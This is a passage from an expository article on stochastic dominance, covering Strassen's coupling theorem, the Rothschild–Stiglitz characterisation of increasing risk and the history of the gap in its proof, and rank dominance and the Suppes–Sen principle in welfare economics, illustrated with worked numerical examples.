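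Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977), in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, studied dominance on partially ordered Polish spaces and credited the coupling to "a result of Strassen". *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) repeats Lindvall's complaint and cites the 1977 paper for an explicit statement. Juillet goes further, finding only two lines on dominance in Strassen's paper and reserving the name "Strassen's theorem" for a result about risk that the paper states in full. Other writers use the name more freely, and *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) applies it even to distributions on the number line, where the quantile coupling is enough.

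Lindvall wrote out a proof of the dominance theorem because no complete one was easily available. The proofs in two standard books covered only compact spaces, and few of the colleagues Lindvall asked had consulted the original paper. This complaint is mostly about presentation, since Lindvall's own proof derives the theorem from Strassen's Theorem 7 in a few lines, using ideas from Strassen's proof of Theorem 11.

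### Pairing whole histories

Kamae and colleagues used the theorem to compare random processes, which unfold over time. Lindvall describes how this works for Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. For example, a child's income might depend only on the parent's income, in the same way in two societies, with children of richer parents having a dominant distribution of income. If the first society starts with the dominant distribution, a monotone coupling can match each of its founding families with a family in the second society that is no richer. Further couplings can then match their descendants in the same way, one generation at a time. No family in the first society ever falls behind its match, so the first society's distribution dominates in every generation.

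This method pairs two processes one step at a time, but coupling an entire family of distributions at once can be harder. On the number line, a single U is enough, because it can serve as the rank for any number of quantile functions. If the distributions improve steadily over time, the value at rank U never falls. *Stochastic Partial Ordering* shows that such a process need not exist for other kinds of outcomes, even when there are only countably many of them. Such a process does exist if, for any two outcomes, the set of outcomes between them is compact, as it always is when the number of outcomes is finite.

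### Dominance as free transport

A coupling can also be read as a plan for moving probability from one distribution to another, where the probability of the pair (x, y) is the amount to move from x to y. The theory of optimal transport assigns a cost to each move and looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Müller and Wiesel, 2026) sets the cost of a move at zero if y is at least as good as x, and above zero otherwise. Under mild technical conditions, P dominates Q exactly when the lowest total cost of turning Q into P is zero.

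For numbers, the cost can be the size of any fall, so that moving from 30 to 25 costs 5 and moving from 25 to 30 is free. The quantile coupling is then a cheapest plan. The average costs for the three running examples are:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| B | 1.25 | 0 | 3.75 |
| C | 3.75 | 2.5 | 0 |

A can be turned into B without lowering any outcome, because B dominates A. Turning C into B requires an average reduction of 2.5, because the quantile coupling lowers 20 to 15 and 25 to 20, each with probability 1/4. Turning B back into C requires an average reduction of 3.75. The difference of 1.25 equals the difference between the means of B and C, and Müller and Wiesel use this relationship to measure how close a pair comes to dominance.

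They trace the observation about zero cost back at least to a 1978 paper by Hansel and Troallic, which related Strassen's theorem to Ford and Fulkerson's work on network flows. The pipes in Roch's proof form a transport problem of this kind, in which downward moves from P to Q are free and no other moves are allowed.

### Orders too irregular for the theorem

The probabilist Hermann Thorisson proposed a working hypothesis that every meaningful relation between distributions should have a counterpart in terms of couplings. Jaffe and Raban (2026), in *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination*, tested it on orders that are not closed. Their main example is an order on sequences over time, in which one sequence ranks at least as high as another if, from some time onwards, it is never lower. Someone might use it to compare two populations that grow and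 spread, ignoring their early history.

This order is not closed. A sequence that is 0 for the first n steps and 1 afterwards eventually catches up with the sequence that is always 1, so it ranks at least as high. But as n grows, these sequences converge to the sequence that is always 0, which never catches up.

Jaffe and Raban show that Strassen's theorem nearly holds for preorders that are a countable union of closed sets, even if they are not closed themselves. If P passes the test for every upper set, then for any ε > 0, some coupling puts the outcomes in the right order with probability at least 1 − ε, but there may be no coupling that achieves probability 1. When P fails some tests, the lowest achievable chance of a wrongly ordered pair equals the largest violation on any upper set. *A Unified Stability Theory for Classical and Monotone Markov Chains* (2024) proves this formula for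 closed orders.

In their simplest counterexample, a number y between 0 and 2 ranks above another such number x only if y exceeds x by *more* than 1. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y be uniform between 1 and 2. For a small ε > 0, we can pair them by setting Y = X + 1 + ε whenever this is at most 2, and matching the remaining values of X with the remaining values of Y. Then Y ranks above X with probability 1 − ε.

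Suppose a coupling had the right order with probability 1. X and Y are almost never equal, so Y would exceed X by more than 1, and their means would differ by more than 1. But the means are 1/2 and 3/2, which differ by exactly 1. A transport plan's cost can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero but cannot equal zero. Jaffe and Raban then embed this example in the order on sequences, so the theorem fails there too.

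### Which other comparisons have couplings?

Families of test functions other than the increasing functions define other ways of ranking distributions. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, worked out which families allow couplings like Strassen's. Their couplings replace each outcome x of the higher-ranked distribution with a lottery that ranks no higher than getting x for certain. With increasing functions, the lottery contains only outcomes no better than x, so the coupling is monotone.

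Yang and Yang's theorem is that every ranked pair has such a coupling if and only if the family is closed under pointwise minimum, meaning that if g₁ and g₂ belong to the family, so does the function k that takes the lower of their two values at each outcome. They credit the "if" part to Strassen and to a 1966 book by Meyer. They prove the converse themselves, for families that contain all constants and satisfy some further closure conditions.

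To sketch the converse, suppose every ranked pair has such a coupling, and consider the lottery that replaces x. Its average value of g₁ is at most g₁(x), and its average value of g₂ is at most g₂(x). Since k is never above either function, its average is at most the lower of g₁(x) and g₂(x), which is k(x). Averaging over x shows that the higher-ranked distribution has at least as high an average value of k. So k agrees with every ranking the family makes, and a separation argument shows that k belongs to the family.

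The weaker order from the example with two goods fails this condition. Its test functions are the sums, with non-negative weights, of the tests "at least as good as a", plus any constant. They include the number of goods a person has and the constant 1. The minimum of the two is 1 for anyone with at least one good and 0 for anyone with none, and no such sum equals it. P and Q have the same average number of goods, but the average of the minimum is 1/2 under P and 1 under Q. Because the minimum is not a test function, P can rank above Q in the weaker order without a supporting coupling.

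Economists use concave functions to represent dislike of risk. The minimum of two concave functions is also concave, so comparisons of risk have couplings too. In these couplings, each outcome is replaced by a lottery with the same mean.

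## When is one distribution riskier than another?

C and A both have a mean of 25, but C always pays between 20 and 30, while A can pay as little as 10 or as much as 40. First-order dominance cannot rank them, but everyone who dislikes risk ranks C at least as high as A.

### Second-order dominance

A person is risk averse if their utility function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of money adds no more to utility than the one before. The square root and the logarithm are concave, but a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 40 is not.

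F second-order dominates G when, at every x,

∫ F(t) dt ≤ ∫ G(t) dt, with both integrals running over all t up to x.

The integral is the expected shortfall below x: the average amount by which the outcome falls short of x, counting any outcome above x as a shortfall of zero. This is because an outcome below x misses every level t between itself and x, and the chance of an outcome at or below t is F(t). For A at x = 25, the outcomes 10 and 20 fall short by 15 and 5, so the expected shortfall is 20/4 = 5. The full table is:

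| x | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 13.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 15 |

These six values are enough, because the shortfall curves are straight between them and rise at the same rate above 40. C's shortfall is never larger than A's, so C dominates A. B also dominates A, since F(t) ≤ G(t) at every t implies the same inequality for the integrals. B and C are still unranked, because B has the larger shortfall at 20 and C has the larger one at 40.

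The shortfall below x also equals x minus the mean when outcomes are capped at x, so that any higher outcome is lowered to x. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, uses this to interpret second-order dominance as having at least as high a mean under every cap. With a cap of 25, C's mean is 23.75 and A's is 20. A cap above every outcome changes nothing, so the dominant distribution must have at least as high an uncapped mean. Its lowest outcome must also be at least as high. B has a higher mean than C but a lower minimum, so neither dominates the other.

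Second-order dominance also amounts to agreement:

F second-order dominates G if and only if E_F[u] ≥ E_G[u] for every increasing concave utility function u.

The proof that agreement implies dominance uses a person who wants to reach y and has no use for more, with utility u(x) = −max(y − x, 0). This function is increasing and concave, and its expected value is minus the expected shortfall below y. If such a person ranks F at least as high as G whatever the value of y, then the expected shortfall below y is never larger under F than under G.

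For the converse, suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Join the points of the graph of u at these outcomes with straight lines. At each outcome x, the result is

u(x) = u(xₙ) − Σ cᵢ max(xᵢ − x, 0), summing from i = 2 to n.

Here cₙ is the slope of the last line, and every other cᵢ is the amount by which the slope drops at xᵢ. None of these numbers is negative, because u is increasing and concave. Expected utility is u(xₙ) minus a weighted sum of expected shortfalls, so a distribution with smaller expected shortfalls at every xᵢ has at least as high an expected utility.

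This is Hadar and Russell's second rule. Hanoch and Levy, who also found it, wanted to cut a list of investments down to an "efficient set" by discarding the dominated ones. Risk-averse people agree about more pairs of investments than people in general, so second-order dominance can rule out more of the list. If the list contains only A and C, for example, second-order dominance rules out A, while first-order dominance rules out neither.

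### The Rothschild–Stiglitz theorem

When means differ, a distribution can second-order dominate another because it pays more, because it is less risky, or both. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, separated risk from the level of payment by comparing X and Y with equal means. They considered outcomes within a bounded range and proved that several ideas of "Y is riskier than X" are equivalent:

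- Every risk averter likes X at least as much as Y.
- Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where the noise Z has mean zero whatever value X takes.
- A series of mean-preserving spreads turns X's distribution into Y's, or into distributions as close to it as we like.
- X's expected shortfall is at most Y's at every level.

A mean-preserving spread moves probability outward from the middle of a distribution without changing the mean. The requirement that every risk averter weakly prefer the less risky distribution applies to all concave utility functions, including those that fall as money increases. The two distributions must therefore have equal means, since u(x) = x and u(x) = −x are both concave. Gajdos and Weymark note that once the means are equal, considering only increasing concave functions gives the same ranking.

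### From C to A

Two spreads turn C into A. The first moves the two 25s to 20 and 30, and the second moves one 20 and one 30 to 10 and 40:

(20, 25, 25, 30) → (20, 20, 30, 30) → (10, 20, 30, 40).

The mean stays at 25 throughout, but for someone whose utility is the square root of the outcome, expected utility falls from 4.987 to 4.975 and then to 4.859.

To describe the same change as noise, we need a coupling in which each outcome of C leads to a lottery with that outcome as its mean. Moving 20 to 10 and 30 to 40 won't do, because the first move is always a loss and the second is always a gain. But we can mix the two destinations:

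- Each 25 goes to 20 or 30, with probability 1/2 each.
- 20 goes to 10 with probability 2/3 and to 40 with probability 1/3.
- 30 goes to 10 with probability 1/3 and to 40 with probability 2/3.

The means of these lotteries are 25, 20 and 30. The joint probabilities show that together they give A:

| From C | To 10 | To 20 | To 30 | To 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
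| 25 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 30 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Probabilists call this a martingale coupling, after the martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. C and A have other martingale couplings. The simplest leaves 20 and 30 unchanged and sends each 25 to 10 or 40 with equal probability, which corresponds to a single spread that moves the two 25s directly to 10 and 40.

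### Why the conditions are equivalent

The proof goes round the conditions in a circle.

**From noise to preference.** If X turns out to be 25, Y is a lottery with mean 25. Because u is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the lottery's expected utility is at most u(25), the utility of its mean. The same is true at every other value of X, so averaging over all values of X gives E[u(Y)] ≤ E[u(X)].

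**From preference to shortfalls.** The utility functions −max(y − x, 0) give the comparison of shortfalls, exactly as before.

Let F and G be the distribution functions of X and Y, and suppose that each has finitely many steps. As the threshold rises, Y's shortfall grows faster than X's where G − F is positive and more slowly where it is negative. X's shortfall is never larger than Y's, so the first nonzero block of G − F must be positive. The means are equal, so the total positive and negative areas must also be equal. Rothschild and Stiglitz repeatedly cancel equal areas from the first positive block and the first negative block. Each cancellation is a mean-preserving spread, and finitely many of them remove the whole difference between F and G.

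The difference between the cumulative distributions of C and A is +1/4 from 10 to 25 and −1/4 from 25 to 40. Both blocks have an area of 3.75, so a single mean-preserving spread accounts for the difference.

Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, credit David Hirshleifer with a simple way to see a spread as added noise. If a spread moves probability from 25 to 10 and 40, we can get the same result by waiting for X's outcome and, if it is 25, playing an extra gamble that may change it to 10 or 40.

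Applying a series of spreads is equivalent to adding noise once. Suppose the possible outcomes are a₁, …, aₙ, and let cᵢⱼ be the probability of replacing aᵢ with aⱼ. Each row of the matrix (cᵢⱼ) sums to 1, and the noise is fair if Σⱼ cᵢⱼaⱼ = aᵢ for every i. The product of two such matrices has the same properties, which completes the circle of implications for finitely many outcomes.

Continuous distributions require limits because, for example, no finite series of the moves used here can turn a certain payment into a uniform distribution. Each move creates only a few new outcomes. Rothschild and Stiglitz approximated both distributions by ones with finitely many steps, and showed that some sequence of the couplings for these approximations converges to a martingale coupling of the original pair. In 1997 Mark Machina and John Pratt defined a spread more generally, as a change in which probability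 leaves an interval and moves to either side of it. With this definition, the series can start at X's own distribution and converge to Y's.

"Riskier" would not be a transitive relation if we defined it by requiring the two distribution functions to cross just once, as C's and A's do. For example, if we take (10, 10, 30, 30) and spread the 10s to 5 and 15, and then the 30s to 25 and 35, each step gives a single crossing, but the first and last distribution functions cross three times. Comparing expected shortfalls avoids this problem, because inequalities between them can be chained. *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2004) describes single crossings as the intuitive building blocks of the order.

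### Why a lower variance is not enough

The noise must have mean zero at *every* value of X. Early drafts of Rothschild and Stiglitz's paper asked only that it be uncorrelated with X, until Arthur Goldberger pointed out that their condition was stronger. An example with three equally likely states shows the difference:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 66.7 |
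| Z | 4 | −8 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| X + Z | 4 | 2 | 24 | 10 | 98.7 |

Z has mean zero and is uncorrelated with X, but it equals 4 whenever X is at its worst. Adding Z to X raises the variance, but it also raises the worst outcome from 0 to 2. A risk-averse person with square-root utility prefers X + Z, which has an expected utility of 2.77, compared with 2.54 for X.

The example also shows that a lower variance doesn't imply less risk in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. But if X is less risky than Y in that sense, its variance is no higher, because −x² is concave. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so an outcome 14 above the mean counts the same as one 14 below it. Someone who mainly wants to avoid very low outcomes would give more weight to the one below.

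Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that ranking by variance agrees with expected utility for all equal-mean gambles only when u is quadratic. James Tobin had conjectured that mean-variance analysis might still be appropriate for a restricted class of distributions. Rothschild and Stiglitz agreed, but replied that the known restrictions were severe. Mean-variance analysis works, for instance, when the distributions differ only by a shift and a uniform stretch. Restricting the distributions to a two-parameter family does not guarantee that it works, since Rothschild and Stiglitz constructed such a family in which some risk averters prefer the higher-variance of two distributions with the same mean.

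Variance has the advantage of ranking every pair of equal-mean distributions for which it is finite, whereas second-order dominance is only a partial order. If the shortfall curves of two equal-mean distributions cross, some risk averters prefer the first and others the second. Rothschild and Stiglitz also considered a much more cautious definition, under which X is less risky than Y only if X is a mixture of Y and the certainty of receiving Y's mean. This definition is hard to dispute but ranks very few pairs. It can't rank C above A, because every mixture of A and a certain 25, except the certain 25 itself, leaves some chance of 10.

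### People who weigh probabilities by rank

For someone who maximises expected utility, always preferring a gamble's mean to the gamble itself is equivalent to disliking every mean-preserving spread, and both hold exactly when the utility function u is concave. Chateauneuf and colleagues explain that the two attitudes are no longer equivalent under rank-dependent utility, where they also depend on the shape of the weighting function π. If u is concave, π(p) ≤ p at every p is enough to guarantee a preference for the mean. Disliking every spread requires the stricter condition that π be convex, meaning that its slope never falls.

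Suppose that a person's utility equals money and that π(1/4) = 0.1, π(1/2) = 0.45 and π(3/4) = 0.6. C is worth 20 + 5(0.6) + 5(0.1) = 23.5 to them. The halfway distribution (20, 20, 30, 30) is worth 20 + 10(0.45) = 24.5, so they prefer it to C even though it is riskier. They would still rather have 25 for certain than either. The pessimist from the second section, with π(p) = p², has a convex π and so would never prefer the riskier of two ranked distributions if u is concave.

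### Unequal means

Second-order dominance between distributions with different means also has a coupling:

F second-order dominates G if and only if some coupling makes the expected value of G's variable, given F's variable, at most F's variable.

Juillet identifies this as Strassen's theorem on submartingales, which are processes whose expected next value is at least the present one. Strassen's version concerns convex functions, and reversing the sign of every outcome gives the version for concave functions.

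The coupling splits a worsening into two steps. The first replaces each outcome of F with the conditional mean of G's variable, which is never higher. The second adds noise with mean zero. If A has an entry fee of 1, for example, it pays (9, 19, 29, 39). C dominates this gamble in the second order but not in the first, because 39 exceeds C's highest payoff. Deducting 1 from each of C's outcomes and then applying the same noise as before turns C into the new gamble.

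### Who proved it first?

Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote in 1970 that they thought their result was new, though the problem was not. In a 1972 addendum, they acknowledged that parts of the theorem were already known in mathematics. Rasmusen and Petrakis name the sources as *Inequalities*, a 1934 book by G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya, and a 1954 book on statistical decisions by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick.

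Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya compared finite lists of numbers with the same total, which economists can read as incomes before and after transfers between rich and poor. In the early 1950s, Blackwell compared statistical experiments, where the "outcomes" are a statistician's beliefs after seeing the data. A more informative experiment spreads these beliefs further apart but leaves their average at the original belief. The mathematics is the same, but here the statistician prefers more spread.

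Strassen's 1965 theorem on the equivalence of preference and noise is more general than Rothschild and Stiglitz's result, because it requires only finite means. Rothschild and Stiglitz left open the case of distributions on the whole number line, and expected the answer to involve "delicate convergence problems of little economic interest".

In *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"*, Rasmusen (2019) recalls that some people complain the 1970 paper should never have been published, since its general ideas were already in the mathematics literature. Rasmusen thinks the paper was much clearer than its predecessors, which made it useful and influential. It also brought together the ideas of risk that economists would want to compare.

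### A gap in the 1970 proof

The equivalence of preference, noise and shortfalls is correct, but the published construction of the spreads has a gap. Rothschild and Stiglitz's spreads use four points, moving some probability from the lower inner point down to the lower outer point and some from the upper inner point up to the upper outer point. Rasmusen and Petrakis found that Rothschild and Stiglitz's proof relies on the first positive block of G − F ending strictly before the first negative block begins. The two blocks can also touch, as they do at 25 for C and A. Rasmusen and Petrakis proposed three-point spreads, which move probability from a single inner point to a point on each side.

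Rothschild replied to them that there was a "glitch" in the proof, but doubted that their paper added much to the literature. According to Rasmusen, the *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published the original article, rejected the note because it did not publish corrections. In 1997, however, the journal published a correction by Leshno, Levy and Spector, *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, which reported an error in the construction, modified the spreads and concluded that all of Rothschild and Stiglitz's results still held. Rasmusen says they had found a different flaw, that the original spreads do not always produce a valid distribution function.

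Petrakis and Rasmusen sent the journal a comment on this correction. *Rasmusen's Mean-Preserving-Spread Story Page* (Rasmusen 2000) reproduces the reply from the editor, Karl Shell. Shell agreed that the point was correct and apologised for probably having treated them unfairly, but said the editorial board did not think it merited publication.

Both corrections wrongly held that the original four-point version was still true and needed only a better proof. Rajat Deb and Tae Kun Seo showed in 2011, according to Abe, that it is false in general and that the three-point version is true. For example, an even chance of 10 or 40 is clearly riskier than a certain payment of 25, but a four-point spread can't turn one into the other, because it has to take probability from two different points and the certain payment has only one. Rasmusen and Petrakis had shown that any three-point spread can be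 written as the sum of two four-point spreads, but they also noted that the intermediate step can require negative probabilities.

Taking limits avoids the problem in this example, because a four-point spread can start from an even chance of 24.99 or 25.01 instead. But a finite series of steps requires a different definition.

Abe's own proof gives a simple procedure for turning the safer lottery into the riskier one when both have finitely many prizes. It starts with the safer lottery. Each step finds the lowest prize that has too little probability, the lowest prize that has too much, and the next prize above that one that has too little. It then moves probability from the middle prize to the other two, in the proportions that preserve the mean, until one of the three has the right amount. The procedure ends after finitely many steps and uses only prizes that at least one of the lotteries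 offers. For C and A, it moves the two 25s to 10 and 40 and then stops.

### A riskier asset can attract more investment

In a second article, *Increasing risk II*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1971) applied their definition to economic decisions, such as how much of a risky asset to hold. Chateauneuf and colleagues summarise the finding for an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. Every risk averter dislikes a mean-preserving spread, so a spread in the risky asset's returns lowers the expected utility of the best portfolio, but it does not necessarily lower the share of that portfolio held in the risky asset.

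Suppose an investor has 100 and can keep it in cash or put some of it into an asset that gains 55% or loses 20% with equal chance. Utility equals final wealth down to 90, below which each further unit lost counts three times. This function is increasing and concave. Now let the asset become riskier, so that the loss of 20% becomes a loss of 10% or 30%, each with probability 1/4. The expected utilities are:

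| Amount in the asset | Original asset | Riskier asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 108.75 | 106.25 |
| 100 | 107.5 | 107.5 |

The investor does best by putting 50 into the original asset but 100 into the riskier one. With 50 invested, the original loss leaves 90, which the spread turns into 95 or 85. Changes below 90 carry triple weight, so the fall to 85 lowers utility more than the rise to 95 raises it, and this holding becomes less attractive. With 100 invested, the original loss leaves 80, which the spread turns into 90 or 70. Utility is a straight line over that range, so this holding is as attractive as before.

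Economists have since looked for narrower kinds of spread, or narrower classes of utility function, for which investors hold less of an asset when it becomes riskier, as expected. *Defining Bad News* takes the first approach and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a change in an asset's returns to reduce the amount that every strictly risk-averse investor holds. In the example, the investor's best possible outcome falls from 108.75 to 107.5 when the asset becomes riskier, so the investor is worse off despite holding twice as much of it.

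## Is a society with a dominant income distribution better off?

If a reform replaces the incomes in A with those in B, the first two people gain and the last two lose 10 each, even though B dominates A. The reform is therefore not a Pareto improvement, which is a change where somebody gains and nobody loses.

Moving to B would be a Pareto improvement if it didn't matter who holds which income. With B's incomes rearranged as (15, 20, 30, 40), the order in B*, the first person gains 5 and nobody loses. For any two populations of equal size, one distribution dominates another exactly when its incomes can be rearranged so that nobody has less than under the other.

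### Rank dominance and the grading principle

Saposnik introduced the term "rank dominance" in 1981. Let x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ be the incomes of n people in one distribution, and y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ the incomes in another. The distribution x rank-dominates y when xₖ ≥ yₖ at every rank k. This is the quantile version of first-order dominance, applied to n people.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes had reached the same idea by thinking about justice between two people. In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966), he asked each of them to rank everything that could happen to either of them in a single list. For example, a man should judge it better for an equally well-off neighbour to receive a thousand dollars than for himself to receive fifty. One outcome is more just than another if it is at least as good for both people and better for one, or if this becomes true when the two swap places in one of the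 outcomes.

Amartya Sen took up the principle in a 1970 book, and it is now called the Suppes–Sen grading principle. For n people, it ranks x at least as high as y if there is a permutation σ of the people such that x(i) ≥ y(σ(i)) for every person i. Here x(i) is the income of person i, whatever their rank.

Rank dominance implies this. Let σ(i) be the person whose rank in y is the same as i's rank in x, with ties broken in any way. If that rank is k, then x(i) = xₖ ≥ yₖ = y(σ(i)).

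Conversely, suppose that such a permutation exists, and take the k poorest people in x. None of them has more than xₖ, so none of their k partners in y has more than xₖ either. At least k people in y therefore have xₖ or less, so yₖ ≤ xₖ. Saposnik proved only the first half in the 1981 article and gave the full equivalence in *On evaluating income distributions* (1983).

For B and A, the permutation pairs people as follows:

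| Person under B | Income | Partner under A | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 40 |

If each pair has probability 1/4, this is a monotone coupling, specifically the quantile coupling from earlier. A coupling can divide one person's probability among several partners, but this is never necessary when the two populations are the same size.

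The proof relies on counting people, so it works only for a finite population. Suppose an infinite population has one person for each integer, and everyone from person 1 upwards has an income of 20 while everyone else has 10. Raising person 0's income to 20 is a Pareto improvement, but moving each person's income to the person numbered one lower has the same result. Treating every rearrangement as equally good would therefore contradict the Pareto principle. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) studies a form of impartiality that avoids this contradiction, but combining it with the Pareto principle still rules out a complete ranking.

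### Which social welfare functions must agree?

Let W be any social welfare function that never falls when someone's income rises and never changes when people swap incomes. Examples are the average income, the lowest income and the number of people with incomes of at least 20. Then W(B) = W(B\*) ≥ W(A), by the same two steps as for gambles, so welfare is at least as high in B as in A under every such W.

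Saposnik proved that all functions in this large class rank a pair of distributions the same way exactly when all functions in a much smaller class, those that add up u(income) for some increasing u, do so. The sums belong to the large class, so they rank a pair the same way whenever the whole class does. If x does not rank-dominate y, one of the step functions from the proof for gambles gives a higher sum for y. One can therefore accept the ranking without accepting that utilities should be added up.

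Anyone who accepts this ranking has to accept that more income is better, whoever gets it. B would still dominate A if its top income were 400 instead of 40. Someone who thinks that one person's great wealth harms the other three would have to subtract that harm from the three's incomes before comparing the distributions, or reject the ranking.

Incomes must also measure the same thing for everyone. Le Breton (1991), in *Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics*, calls the assumption that people are identical "very demanding", since family size, age and health all affect what an income is worth. Suppose the third person has an illness that costs 10 a year to treat. After this cost, the incomes in ascending order are (10, 20, 20, 40) under A and (10, 15, 30, 40) under B, and neither distribution dominates.

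Comparing levels in this way is less ambitious than comparing gains. To apply the grading principle, we need to know whether 20 for one person is at least as good as 20 for another, but not whose gain of 5 matters more. *Extensive measurement* lists Suppes, Sen, Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi among those who have used and defended comparisons of levels.

Suppes had doubts about how much the principle could achieve. His article ends with a game that has seven possible consequences for the players. One outcome gives one player the best consequence and the other the worst, while another gives them the third and fourth best. The principle cannot rank these outcomes, although Suppes thought the second seemed fairer. For the same reason, it cannot rank B and C. Ranking such pairs requires some aversion to inequality.

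### Who loses, and what were they entitled to?

Almost everyone can lose income when a society moves to a dominant distribution. If incomes change from A = (10, 20, 30, 40) to (40, 15, 20, 30), which has the same distribution as B, the first person gains 30 and the other three lose 5, 10 and 10. The poorest person cannot lose, because the lowest income in the dominant distribution is at least as high as before, but everyone else could, even in a population of a million.

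Three of the four would presumably vote against that change. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, separate how a group should decide from which outcome is better. They see no inconsistency in approving of a voting procedure while objecting morally to its result. A majority against the change therefore does not prove that the change is bad, though it does show how little the verdict depends on the Pareto principle.

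The objection from entitlement is harder to answer. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, work on income distribution often assumes that everyone has an equal right to whatever is available and that nobody can claim special treatment. But the move from A to B could happen because the second person steals 10 from each of the last two, while the first person finds 5 in the street. It could also happen through a tax that everybody accepts as fair. The distributions are the same in both cases, so dominance cannot distinguish the theft from the tax.

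One reply is to exclude outcomes that involve theft before ranking the rest. d'Aspremont and Gevers allow the set of alternatives to leave out those that violate legal or human rights. This works for theft, but not for weaker claims, such as that of someone who worked hard for an income but has no right to keep all of it. Such claims have to be included in the description of each outcome, which therefore can't be just a list of incomes.

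Another reply is that those who gain can compensate those who lose. If the second person pays 10 to each of the last two, B becomes B*, and nobody is worse off than under A. If every rearrangement of an attainable distribution is also attainable, then any attainable distribution that strictly dominates A has a rearrangement that is a Pareto improvement on A. Saposnik (1983) calls such a symmetry condition "equal opportunity" and shows that it is exactly the condition under which every Pareto-optimal distribution is undominated by rank. The condition holds if total income does not depend on how people divide it. In practice, taxes and transfers usually affect how much people earn, so compensation may be too costly. The government then has to choose between A and B themselves, and whether it accepts anonymity matters to that choice.

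### Following the same people over time

Anonymity also affects how economists describe growth. A growth incidence curve shows the percentage growth of income at each rank, comparing the poorest tenth at the start with the poorest tenth at the end, and so on. If the curve is never below zero, the final distribution dominates the initial one. But the people in the poorest tenth may have changed. A non-anonymous curve instead follows the people who started at each rank:

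| Starting rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, by rank | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A to B, same people | 50% | 100% | −33% | −25% |

In *Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, income mobility and social welfare dominance*, Bourguignon (2011) compared countries this way, treating each country's income per head as one observation. Between 1995 and 2002, India and Bosnia moved from the third tenth of countries to the fourth. Their fast growth appears in the third tenth of the non-anonymous curve, but the ordinary curve shows only part of it because other countries had replaced them in that tenth. Bourguignon also cites a simulation of Indonesia's 1997 crisis in which the ordinary curve suggests that the poor suffered most, although people who were poor before the crisis did better than average.

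In the United States, the two curves have differed for decades. Berman and Bourguignon (2020), in *Mobility and Inequality in US Growth, 1968–2018*, found that labour income tended to grow faster at higher ranks, as expected when inequality is rising. When they followed the same people over time, income grew about equally across starting ranks or slightly faster for those who started lower.

This downward slope is weaker evidence that growth favours the poor than it seems. If the four people in A swapped incomes, the person with 10 could only move up and the person with 40 could only move down, so the non-anonymous curve would slope downwards even though the distribution had not changed. Errors in survey answers create the same slope, because someone whose income the survey understates in the first year will usually seem to gain by the last. Berman and Bourguignon found a flatter curve when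 they looked only at full-time workers of similar age, which removes some of the income changes caused by starting a career or changing hours.

Which curve to use depends on the question. *Removing the anonymity axiom in assessing pro-poor growth* points out that most studies of whether growth helps the poor are meant to establish whether a policy benefited the people who were poor at the start, for which an anonymous comparison can be very incomplete. Bourguignon goes further and makes social welfare depend on both initial and final income, arguing that the "status quo matters". Palmisano and Peragine, in *The distributional incidence of growth*, use people's initial rank and the change in their income.

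A defender of anonymity can reply that these approaches give special weight to whichever distribution happened to come first. If B had come first and a reform replaced it with A, the first two people would lose. If neither distribution is in force yet, calling the third person's 20 a loss assumes that this person was going to get 30.

### Choosing without knowing one's own position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what position they would hold. He used this idea to argue for judging a society by its worst-off members. Saposnik observed in 1981 that this standard suits a person who expects to hold the lowest rank, while rank dominance suits a person who thinks every rank equally likely. For the second person, an income distribution is a gamble, and anyone who prefers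 more income to less will choose a dominant distribution over one it dominates.

The chances need not be equal. Saposnik (1988), in *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, considered people who are unsure of their position and have their own subjective probabilities. Suppose that someone expects to be at rank k with probability pₖ, whichever distribution comes about. The expected utilities of x and y are then

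Σ pₖu(xₖ) and Σ pₖu(yₖ).

If x rank-dominates y, no term in the first sum is smaller than the matching term in the second. The expected utility of B exceeds that of A by p₁[u(15) − u(10)]. People can differ in their probabilities and utility functions, and still none of them will prefer A. Rank dominance therefore implies Pareto dominance in expected utility, and this result requires no comparison of utility between people.

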